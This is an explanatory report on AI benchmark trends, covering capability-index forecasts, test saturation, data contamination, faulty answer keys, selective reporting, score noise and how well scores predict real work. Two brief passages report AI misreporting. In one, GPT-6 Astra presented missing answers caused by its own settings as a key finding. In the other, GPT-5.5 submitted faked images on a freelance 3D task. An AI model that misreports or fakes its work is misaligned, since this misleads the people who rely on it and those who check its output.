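| Quadratic | It grows by the same amount each year |
| Power law | It grows as a power of time |
| Exponential | It grows by the same percentage each year |
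| Hyperbolic | It becomes infinite at a finite date |

A flexible curve can fit old data well and still forecast badly, so the researchers fitted each curve to the early data alone, used it to predict the later scores, and measured the error. They then added one more observation to the early data and repeated this. They had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors in predicting the next six months of scores.

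Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Across those three, the separate lines predicted best, showing a one-off jump for reasoning models and then progress two to three times as fast. Several of the accelerating curves also predicted well on each measure, so the test supports an acceleration more firmly than any particular rate. The choice of curve matters for long forecasts because a straight line and an exponential that agree today can be far apart in three years.

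Testing on later data does not remove all hindsight. When the researchers decided in 2026 to separate reasoning models from the rest, they already knew that reasoning models had done well. A forecaster in early 2024 would have had no reason to draw a second line. The three measures also overlap, since they cover many of the same models and the ECI includes mathematics and coding tests, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate confirmations would be.

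On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted scores best. The test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on these conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend hard to detect.

Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration "may not be as general as the headline numbers suggest", because the three measures that sped up draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes training cheap. Progress on WeirdML did not speed up even though a computer can check its answers too, which complicates this explanation a little. Faster progress may require both automatic checking and a reason for developers to train for that kind of task.

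### Why scores look slow, then sudden

Even perfectly steady progress produces an uneven line on a single test. Suppose capability rises by 14 ECI points a year and designers release a test on which the best model scores 5%. With a slope of 0.2 in the ECI formula, the best score would develop like this:

| Months after release | Best score | Gain in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | |
| 6 | 18% | 13 points |
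| 12 | 46% | 29 points |
| 18 | 78% | 31 points |
| 24 | 93% | 16 points |
| 30 | 98% | 5 points |

A straight line through the first six months would predict a score of 43% at month 18, but the real score is 78%. A line through months 6 to 18 would predict 108% at month 24.

Designers have good reason to build tests on which models start with low scores, since a test on which models already score 80% would soon be useless. But this means almost every new chart begins with its flattest part. Readers see models fail with little sign of improvement, then master the test within a year or so. If designers keep replacing mastered tests with ones that models fail, this pattern can repeat without any change in the underlying pace of progress.

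The same arithmetic gives a rough lifetime for a test. At a slope of 0.2, raising a score from 5% to 95% takes about 29 ECI points, or two years at the current rate of 14 points a year. At the older rate of 6 points a year, it would take five years. A new test that is as hard for the best models of its time as earlier tests were for theirs would therefore last less than half as long. A test with a shallower slope lasts much longer. At WeirdML's slope of 0.08, the same rise would take about 74 points, or more than five years at the current rate.

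### FrontierMath Tier 4

QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best score on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, rose from about 5% at its launch in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives two scores from in between:

| Release | Model | Score | Right answers for each wrong one |
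|---|---|---|---|
| By July 2025 | Best model at the tier's launch | About 5% | 0.05 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | About 75% | 3 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 7 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 41 |

Fable 5 scored 13 points higher than GPT-5.5, and Astra scored only about 10 points higher than Fable 5. But the figure in the last column more than doubles from GPT-5.5 to Fable 5 and rises more than fivefold from Fable 5 to Astra. Because the ECI uses an S-shaped curve to relate scores to capability, Astra's smaller gain in points represents a larger gain in capability.

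That conclusion is shaky because so few errors remain. An error rate of 2.4% is one wrong answer in about 42, and a second wrong answer would cut the figure in the last column from 41 to 20. Tier 4 can show that Astra is very good at problems of this kind, but it can hardly measure how much better the next model is. Epoch AI has declared the tier saturated.

At the rate in the imaginary example, a rise from 5% to 97.6% would take more than two years, but scores on Tier 4 rose that much in 14 months. Developers may have improved their models faster in mathematics than in general, or the problems may be so similar in difficulty that models began solving most of them at about the same time. The later scores also come from a revised version of the tier, so repaired problems may account for some of the rise. Claude Opus 4.5 was still below 10% in early 2026, according to The Decoder, while Fable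 5 scored 88%. Fable 5's ECI score is 12.5 points higher, which is less than a year of progress at the current pace.

Some progress, such as faster work, does not appear in a score. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations of completion time, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75. Tests that also record time or cost may therefore stay useful for a while after scores approach the maximum.

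### Which tests wear out

Akhtar and colleagues looked for the properties of language tests that saturate. Their saturation index compares the score gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models with the gap's statistical noise. They drew their 60 tests mainly from developers' reports and widely cited papers, and 23 researchers recorded each test's age, size, format and other features.

Of the 60 tests, 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning that they had stopped separating the best models. Even among tests less than two years old, the share was 42.9%, compared with 54.5% among those more than five years old. This increase with age is modest and not statistically significant, although age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation in an analysis of all the features together.

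The study used a snapshot of leaderboards rather than following each test from its release, so it may understate how many old tests have worn out. Companies stop reporting scores on a test once their models master it, which leaves its leaderboard with a mix of older models whose scores are quite different. Akhtar and colleagues list BIG-bench Hard as unsaturated, although leading models had passed 90% by early 2025. They left out BIG-bench itself because its leaderboard was out of date.

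The other consistent predictor was size, with larger tests less saturated. This is partly because the formula assumes less noise when a test has more questions. If the top model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88%, the saturation index is 0.96 for a test with 400 questions and 0.78 for one with 14,079. The advice to build larger tests is sound because they separate close models better, but the correlation is not independent evidence for it.

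The researchers found no significant difference in saturation between public tests and private ones, whose questions are kept from the public and from developers. However, only four of the 60 tests were private. If private tests saturated half as often as public ones, the expected difference among those four would be one test, which no analysis could distinguish from chance. Hiding the questions may still slow saturation, and even if it doesn't, it can protect a test against memorised answers.

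Tests written or selected by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones, and Akhtar and colleagues present this as a sign that careful design extends a test's life. The crowdsourced tests were older on average, which would make them more saturated regardless of design. Experts' tests were also less saturated than crowdsourced tests of similar age, but each group had so few tests that the advantage is plausible but not established. Questions with open-ended answers lasted no longer than multiple-choice questions.

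Ott and colleagues sorted the score histories of AI benchmarks in 2022 and found that about a third rose early and then levelled off. This shows that saturation is an old problem, but the histories end before the current generation of models, so they can't be used to estimate how long a test released today will last.

### Forecasts and what happened

Later models can confirm or refute forecasts based on the ECI trend. In the data up to December 2025, the highest score was 154.0, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Extending the faster rate of 15.5 points a year from that model's release gives 162.6 for 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 scored 162.5. The older rate of 8.3 points a year would have given 158.6.

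Epoch AI published explicit projections with its September analysis. To estimate their uncertainty, the researchers refitted the line to 500 resampled versions of the index and allowed for the scatter of individual models around each line:

| Date | Projected record | 90% interval | Best score reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | About 166 | 162–171 | 166 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Mid-November 2026 | 168 | 164–174 | 173 (late 2026) |

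The first projection was almost exact. The second was about five points too low, or around four months of progress at 14 points a year. However, 173 is still inside the interval.

Some of those five points may not be progress. Epoch AI changed its statistical method in November, and new results can also change older models' scores. GPT-5.1 went from 149.6 in the September data to 151 on the later page. Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 when Astra took the lead, but Mantell and Stewart put it at 166 in October. Shifts of one or two points would explain part of the miss, but the newest models would still be somewhat ahead of the line.

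These forecasts covered less than a year, during which the main method of improving models stayed the same. A change of method is much harder to anticipate. Extending the trend for models without long reasoning would have given a forecast record of about 144 for June 2026, nearly 19 points below Fable 5's score. Epoch AI's intervals account for noise in the scores and scatter around the trend, but not for another shift like the one to long reasoning, so they are probably too narrow for forecasts several years ahead.

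## Leaked questions, wrong answers and unequal test conditions

The forecasts based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) assume that benchmark scores mean the same thing from one year to the next. As with METR's task lengths, an error that affects every model equally does not change the trend. But leaked questions, faulty answers and changing test conditions can affect newer and older models differently, making progress look faster or slower than it is.

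### How questions leak

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, is often accidental. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where people post benchmark questions with their solutions. A model can then recall an answer instead of working it out. Developers try to prevent this by removing training text that matches test questions, but their filters often miss reworded questions.

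Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much such filters miss. They searched the public training data of Olmo 3, a language model, for examples that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in a CodeForces test of contest programming and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No single filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. One of Olmo's training sets also contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle test, until the Olmo team fixed the mistake.

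Some of these duplicates are hard to call leaks. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, a routine programming task, and a model that learned it from ordinary code has learned something useful. The important question is whether training on such duplicates improves a general skill or only the score on one test.

Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on reworded questions from half of MuSR, a reasoning test. When they mixed these into other data at a realistic rate of about 4 examples in 10,000, scores on the other half of MuSR rose by 10–11 percentage points. In a separate experiment with more concentrated training, Olmo's MuSR score rose by about 20 points while its score on a related test of detective stories stayed flat. This suggests the model got better at MuSR's kind of question without getting better at reasoning, although the detective test was so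 hard for Olmo that a small improvement might not have shown up. The 10–11 point rise shows how much a leak of this kind could raise scores, but the researchers found no reworded MuSR questions in the Olmo data they searched.

### Detecting leaks without the training data

Most leading developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders have to look for signs of contamination in a model's answers. One method is to give the model the beginning of a test question and see whether it can complete the question word for word. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave two models the first 60% of questions from several mathematics tests:

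| Test | Questions Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed exactly | Questions Llama 3.1 8B completed exactly |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.0% of those from LiveMathBench. The sharp drop on tests from 2025, which came out after the model, is strong evidence that Qwen had memorised the older tests. A model that cannot complete the questions may still have seen them, since it could remember an answer without being able to recite the question.

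Another method is to write fresh questions of the same kind. GSM1k consists of new arithmetic problems written to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a popular test of school mathematics. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) reports that some model families scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, while others did about equally well on both sets. This difference suggests that some developers' models depend more on familiar questions than others do. The comparison works only if the new questions are no harder than the old ones.

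Rewording the original questions takes less work, but Opoku and Banahene found that it can miss much of the effect of a leak. They deliberately trained four models on the original wording of 100 GSM8K questions. Relative to questions they had not leaked, accuracy rose by 25 points on that wording and by 19 points on reworded versions that the models had never seen. An auditor comparing the two versions would see a gap of only 6 points and miss about 76% of the effect (95% interval 50–113%).

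The researchers also tested five openly available models on GSM8K and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and found no sign of contamination. For four of the ten combinations of model and test, they could rule out an advantage of more than about five points on the original wording. If 76% of the effect is hidden, though, five visible points would mean a total effect of about 21 points. The hidden share may differ for real leaks, because a model may learn a question differently when it appears once in a huge collection of text than when researchers train the model on it directly.

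Rewording questions can also wrongly suggest that a model has seen the test. Opoku and Banahene cite a study of HellaSwag in which models with no known exposure to the test scored about 21 points lower on the reworded questions, apparently because the new wording made them harder. An auditor can check for this by rewording questions that have never been public and seeing whether scores on those also fall.

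### Why a stable ranking does not protect a trend

Researchers sometimes defend a benchmark by showing that the order of the models hardly changes when they reword or remove questions. Paul, in *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, reports rank correlations above 0.9 after rewording 264,761 questions. But a trend also depends on the distances between models, as this invented example shows:

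| Release year | Real capability | Added by leaks | Measured capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 130 | 0 | 130 |
| 2025 | 140 | 2 | 142 |
| 2026 | 150 | 4 | 154 |

The measured order is right, but progress appears to be 12 points a year instead of 10. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) also makes the general point that contamination can cause apparent progress on a test to differ from real progress in the underlying skill.

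*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives a real example of a trend that changed while the ranking held. It estimates how fast the price of a given level of AI capability fell between January 2025 and July 2026, using a capability scale similar to the ECI. Ten benchmarks connect the older models on the scale to the newer ones. Six of them (MMLU, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC) looked suspect because models with the same overall capability but from different years scored differently on them. Contamination could explain the pattern, but so could other differences between older and newer models.

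Without the six tests, the ranking of 496 models was almost identical (a correlation of 0.998), but the estimated fall in prices slowed under all three of Zhu's ways of handling uncertainty in the capability estimates. The table gives the annual fall in the natural logarithm of the price, with the equivalent percentage:

| Treatment of uncertainty | All ten tests | Without the six |
|---|---|---|
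| Ignore it | 0.89 (59%) | 0.38 (32%) |
| Correct the estimates for it | 0.75 (53%) | 0.35 (30%) |
| Draw from each model's plausible range | 0.51 (40%) | 0.34 (29%) |

Zhu had chosen only the last method in advance. Its change of 0.17 is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, while the other two changes are clearly larger than chance would produce.

To compare prices at equal capability, Zhu has to estimate how much more developers charge for a more capable model. Removing the six tests changed the distances between models on the capability scale, which halved that estimate. The average capability of the models on sale rose by about the same amount either way, 1.48 standard deviations with all ten tests and 1.55 without the six. Zhu's result is therefore not evidence that leaks exaggerated the growth of AI capability. It does show that a rate that depends on the distances between models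 can change a lot even when their ranking stays almost the same.

### Wrong answers and faulty grading

Benchmarks also contain mistakes. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) describes ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and grading programs that reject correct answers. For one GSM8K question about the price of popsicles and ice cream, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

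On a sound question, models that do well on the rest of the test should succeed more often than weaker models. The researchers searched nine benchmarks for questions that did not fit this pattern and had experts review the 50 most suspicious in each.

Stanford HAI cites a study by Truong and colleagues for error rates ranging from 2% on MMLU's mathematics questions to 42% on GSM8K, but those figures are almost certainly counts out of 50 rather than percentages. With 50 questions, every percentage must be an even number, yet the AI Index chart includes 9%, 23% and 31%. The study's highest figure is 84%, which is 42 out of 50. That is the error rate among the most suspicious questions, and the rate for a whole benchmark is usually much lower. Truong and colleagues estimate that about 5% of GSM8K questions are invalid, although a set of human labels they used marks 88 of 997 questions, or 9%,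 as invalid. When they also counted grading faults, about 30 of the first 100 questions were invalid, nearly all of them because of the grader.

Wrong keys create a false ceiling. Suppose 5% of a test's keys are wrong and a model never gives the wrong answer that the key expects:

| Share of questions the model really gets right | Score |
|---|---|
| 80% | 76% |
| 90% | 85.5% |
| 99% | 94.1% |
| 100% | 95% |

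A model that improves from 90% to 99% makes a tenth as many mistakes, but with wrong answer keys its recorded error rate falls only from 14.5% to 5.9%. With a slope of 0.2 in the ECI formula, the real improvement is 12 points, but the recorded improvement is only about 5. Wrong keys therefore make progress look slower as models approach the ceiling, whereas contamination tends to make scores too high. Epoch AI's correction for faulty questions helps only if Epoch AI knows how many there are.

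A score above the false ceiling is a warning sign. To score 97% on this test, a model would have to match at least two-fifths of the wrong answers in the key. The model might have memorised them, as models seem to have done with some faulty SWE-bench Verified tasks, or made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the test.

Correcting a benchmark can change how models rank as well as their scores. On GSM8K, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after other researchers revised the questions. FrontierMath's many faulty problems were corrected in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Digital Applied (2026) reports that every model's score rose but the ranking stayed much the same. A chart that combined FrontierMath scores from before and after the correction would show a jump that didn't come from better models.

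According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, the benchmark's organisers offered rewards to people who reported errors. They also looked for questions that a model answered correctly with web search but incorrectly without it, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online. Models' scores on the final version were similar to their earlier scores.

### Training to the test and choosing what to publish

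Developers can also raise scores on purpose, by training on questions similar to a test's or by publishing only their best results. Stanford HAI describes criticism of Meta for using special versions of its Llama 4 model to improve its leaderboard rankings, and possibly for training on test questions. Meta disputed the claims. Together, this criticism, the differences between model families on GSM1k, and Epoch AI's evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more for benchmarks suggest that scores overstate the abilities of some developers' models more than others, but they don't provide a reliable way to correct a particular model's score.

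Publishing only the best result raises scores even if nobody trains on the test. Stanford HAI cites an analysis arguing that companies could try out several versions of a model on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI answers, before listing one publicly. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions and chance typically moves each one's rating up or down by 10 points. On average, the highest rating will be about 15 points too high. In March 2026, fewer than 25 points separated the best models of the top four companies on Arena.

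Long-term trends may be especially vulnerable to selective reporting by developers. Comparisons between years depend most on the ten benchmarks that connect older and newer models, and in Zhu's data, developers supplied 40% of the scores on those benchmarks but only 19% of the scores on the others.

A private test set prevents questions from leaking through public websites. But developers can still train on similar problems, as the MuSR experiment shows, or choose which version of a model to submit. If a model runs on its developer's computers, the tester must send the questions there and rely on an agreement that the developer won't keep them or train on them.

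Developers can sometimes see the contents of a "private" benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, owns them and can see the solutions, except for a set that Epoch AI holds back. This access does not show that OpenAI trained on the problems, but it means that other companies' models were not tested on equal terms. Secrecy also makes errors harder to find because few outsiders can check the answers. FrontierMath's major correction came about 19 months after its launch.

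### Prompts, effort and spending

Two scores can differ because the testers used different prompts, gave the models different tools or allowed a different number of attempts. Stanford HAI notes that non-standard prompting makes comparisons between models unreliable.

A reasoning model's score also depends on how long it works on each question. Artificial Analysis measured the cost per task on version 5 of its Intelligence Index:

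| Model and effort setting | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, maximum | 55 | $1.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 35 | $0.98 |

Opus 5.5 scored 23 points higher at ten times the cost. At maximum effort it was three points ahead of Sol, but at low effort it was 20 points behind Sol at a fairly similar cost, and a point behind Claude Haiku 5.5 running at maximum effort. The best model therefore depends on the budget, and a chart of only each model's highest score mixes gains from better models with gains from higher spending.

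Plotting scores at equal cost would separate the two, but the necessary records are often missing. The cost of a task depends on the price of each token and how many tokens the model uses. Zhu had token counts only from the summer of 2026 and had to assume that they also applied to earlier months, so Zhu could not establish whether the cost of a completed task had risen or fallen.

Changes in test method can make old models look worse than they were. Many early results come from models that had to answer immediately, without tools or written-out reasoning. Codex's gains from chain-of-thought prompting on BIG-bench Hard show how large the effect can be. Suppose an old model scored 30% with a direct answer and would have scored 45% with written-out reasoning, and a new model scores 80% with reasoning. A chart of the reported scores would show a gain of 50 points, of which 15 come from the change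 in method.

Those 15 points count as progress in a chart of what people could get AI to do, since better prompting was a real advance, but not in a chart of how much the models themselves improved.

The format of a prompt can also affect scores. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models, which had learned to continue text but not to hold a conversation, did much worse on MATH-500 when the prompt used the official chat format. Much of the apparent gain from further training came from learning that format. The most direct remedy is to retest old models under current conditions, if the models are still available.

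### How much of a score is chance

Even a flawless test under equal conditions measures ability imprecisely, because it contains a limited number of questions. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A model's score on one test usually falls within about two standard errors of its average over many tests with similar questions. On the 40 CritPt physics problems in the Intelligence Index, GPT-6 Astra scored 72%. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.72 \times 0.28 / 40}$, or 7.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 58% to 86%. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 2,000 questions.

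Repeating the same questions reduces only some of this error. If Astra had a 72% chance of solving every problem, averaging five attempts at each would reduce the standard error to 3.2 points. If it always solved some problems and always failed the others, repeating them would not reduce the error at all. Its real results probably lie between these extremes. Only a larger set of questions reduces the error from the designers' choice of problems.

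Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise than their separate confidence intervals suggest, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61% on the physics problems, 11 points below Astra. If each model had one attempt per problem and their successes were unrelated, the standard error of the gap would be 10.5 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance. If Astra had solved everything that Opus solved and a few more problems, the standard error would be only 4.9 points, and the lead would be fairly convincing. Readers can't tell from the total scores which case applies, which is a good reason for testers to publish results for each question.

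Chance also pushes record scores upward. Suppose ten models would each score 60% on average, and each takes a 40-question test once. If their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 72% on average. If companies released these models one after another, the record would rise by about 12 points even though the models were equally good.

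## How well scores predict real work

Even a test with no leaked questions, errors in the answer key or sampling noise can poorly predict whether a model could do a job. A task's designer has already done part of the work by defining the problem, gathering the files and deciding what counts as success. In one task from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, the model acts as an account manager at a medical equipment company. It receives a customer's request and a price spreadsheet, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards online and prepares a quote in Excel. A real account manager might also have to find out which price list is current, or notice that the customer has asked for the wrong product.

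The model also gets only one prompt and submits one set of files. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that workers usually go back and forth with a client or manager to settle what they should produce. And most tests ignore what a mistake costs. Suppose a model drafts 100 contracts, of which 95 are sound and save a company $100 each, while the other five contain errors that cost $3,000 each. A test would give the model 95%, but the company would lose $5,500.

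Even a model that did every computer task well could not do everything most jobs require. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges that Claude Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but adds that "using a computer" is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

### Epoch AI's trial with its own work

Epoch AI has tried to measure this gap using its own staff's work. In results published on 17 November 2026, Hong tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on the ECI. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. Six days earlier, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2's record ECI score was above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

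In an October round of the project, Epoch AI had six models attempt 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account, according to Mantell and Stewart. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Staff graded the results by hand against a rubric, a list of the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work.

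Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. A human employee who submitted the same work would have had to revise or redo all of it. The leading models handled coding and data analysis fairly well but did worse on tasks that needed judgement. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read easily, even though it had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style to follow. A program that checks whether code runs would not catch either mistake.

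A score of 65% does not mean that the models are two-thirds of the way to doing the job. They may have met the easier requirements, and acceptable work has to meet all of them. If a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one independently, its chance of producing acceptable work is:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
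| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Real requirements are not independent, so the true curve is probably less steep. But the arithmetic shows how a model could improve on a rubric for years before it saved anyone much work, and then become useful quite quickly.

The trial is too small to show how often models fail. A model that could do one in five tasks of this kind would still fail all 11 about 9% of the time. The tasks come from one research organisation, whose staff also set the standard. A second reviewer might not give full marks to human work either, since maintainers in METR's study of code rejected some human patches that projects had already merged. Most new employees also get feedback before anyone judges their work finished.

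Feedback may not have been enough, though. In February, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over some of his own tasks to AI models, which failed all of them. One task was to analyse data and write an article about the results. After two rounds of comments, Claude Opus 4.5's article still had so many problems with style and accuracy that Ho would have preferred to start again, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*.

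Hong and colleagues have since removed a basic chart-making task from Epoch AI's tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. This is good evidence of practical value, but removing the task also lowers later scores. If Epoch AI drops every task that models learn to do, the tests will always consist of tasks they fail.

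### Benchmarks built from paid work

Larger benchmarks cover more kinds of work. OpenAI built GDPval, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index (RLI), and SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, built GDPx:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | GDPx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, written by professionals | 240 past freelance projects | 206, made with 14 specialised data suppliers |
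| Fields | 44 occupations | Mostly design, video, audio and other multimedia | 11 fields, such as chip design and law |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | Not given |
| What counts as success | An expert prefers the model's work or calls it a tie | Human reviewers rate it at least as good as the freelancer's | Meeting the task's criteria, all-or-nothing by default in law and finance |
| Best score at launch | "Approaching" experts | 2.5% (October 2025) | 12% (November 2026) |
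| Latest best score | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) | 19.3% (late November 2026) |

For GDPval, OpenAI started with the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy and chose occupations that people do largely on computers. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. *GDPval* (Patwardhan et al., 2026) found roughly linear improvement over time. GPT-5.2 Pro won or tied 74% of its comparisons, with 60% wins and 14% ties. Newer models would probably score higher.

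Some GDPval tasks also become easier with age. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% are set on a date that has now passed, including one that requires a forecast of the energy market in the first half of 2025. A model with web access can now look up what happened.

The RLI's projects come from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Clients paid about $600 per project on average. One project asked for a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of the earbuds' features, which took the freelancer 60 hours. Another asked for an arrangement of *Singing in the Rain* for specific instruments and took 30 hours. The builders chose projects whose results a reviewer could judge by looking or listening, which is why so many involve multimedia.

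The RLI record rose from 4.17% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5's score as 16.1%, probably because that figure dates from before testing was finished. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that US export controls interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects. Thirty-five successes in 218 projects would give 16.1%, and 38 in all 240 would give 15.8%.

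Part of the increase came from a better agent harness and more spending. In the July round, a second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for corrections. Each agent had up to 24 hours, compared with one hour for the first agents. Fable 5 could spend $150 per project and the other models $50. The increase is still a real advance in what AI can deliver, but it does not measure the improvement in the model alone.

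GDPx has the newest results. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) that a benchmark should cover the fields where the best models will be most valuable, so they left out industries such as government and real estate. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 12% when GDPx came out on 1 November. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 16.4%. With 206 tasks, the rise from 12% to 19.3% is about twice its standard error, so it is probably more than luck.

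The overall scores also count refusals as failures. Safety filters sometimes block the leading models from tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (research on making AI systems behave as intended). The penalty is fair if GDPx measures usefulness, since a company that needs biology work gets no help from a model that refuses it, but it misleads readers who want to know how capable the model is.

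### Why the scores differ so much

Much of the variation in scores comes from the tests. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 scored 4% on the RLI and 30% on APEX-Agents, a test of tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law. Brand and Burnham thought Opus 4.6 might beat GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% on GDPval. The same model could therefore look nearly useless on one benchmark and better than most professionals on another.

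Task length does not explain this pattern. APEX-Agents tasks take experts about two hours, less than a third of the GDPval average, but models score much lower on them. Their designers used language models to make the tasks harder and put the relevant files among many irrelevant ones, while GDPval supplies only what the model needs. According to 新智元, the idea that longer tasks are harder for AI does not hold on the RLI either.

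Scores also depend on the tools available. Brand and Burnham note that one RLI set-up ran on Linux, where Photoshop does not work, and another relied on a separate video generator that drew text badly. A low score on the earbuds project might therefore reflect missing software as much as a lack of skill.

The choice of grader can more than double a score. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human reviewers with AI judges, the judges overstated GPT-5.5's success rate by a factor of nearly three and Opus 4.8's by a factor of about two and a half. In one 3D project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of its model, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the 3D file. The AI judges put the models in roughly the right order, so they may be good enough for ranking models but not for estimating how much work AI can do.

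These percentages don't measure the share of the economy that AI could automate. Brand and Burnham expect AI systems with high scores to change jobs the way coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time producing work and more time delegating and checking it.

### Evidence from people using AI

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, estimates how often the company's agents complete work that its researchers need. In October, agents working unaided completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

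METR's time-horizon formula gives a rough way to compare these figures with test results. If a typical task in this range takes a person about 2 hours 50 minutes and the slope is 0.6, as on METR's tasks, the 50% horizon rose from about 42 minutes in March to 2 hours 20 minutes in October. That is a doubling every four months, close to the 3.6 months on METR's updated chart. But on METR's tests, recent models have a horizon of about a working week, roughly 17 times as long. At METR's doubling rate, OpenAI's internal work would be about 15 months behind the tests.

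This estimate depends heavily on the assumed slope and on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. The rise from 23% to 46% understates progress if researchers gave agents harder tasks as the agents improved, and overstates it if they learned which tasks agents do well. OpenAI is also evaluating its own products. *OpenAI's research starts compounding on itself* (Linford, 2026) reports the company's September figure of 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, which measures how much work agents do, not how much of it is useful.

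METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured the benefit to people more directly. It randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Fable 5's RLI score was nearly four times that of Opus 4.6. The two ratios measure different things, but a large jump in a score need not make people faster by the same factor.

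Whole research projects remain much harder. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a new training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion but calls its findings tentative. An agent that can complete half of the short tasks in a research project might still be unable to decide which project is worth doing.

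### Overstated or delayed?

These results may mean that benchmarks overstate how useful models are. Designers choose tasks they can grade, developers train models on similar tasks, and scores rise fastest where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's trials fit this view, since the models with the highest general scores failed at the kind of work that tests tend to leave out. If the missing skill is judgement, further gains on existing tests might do little to improve it.

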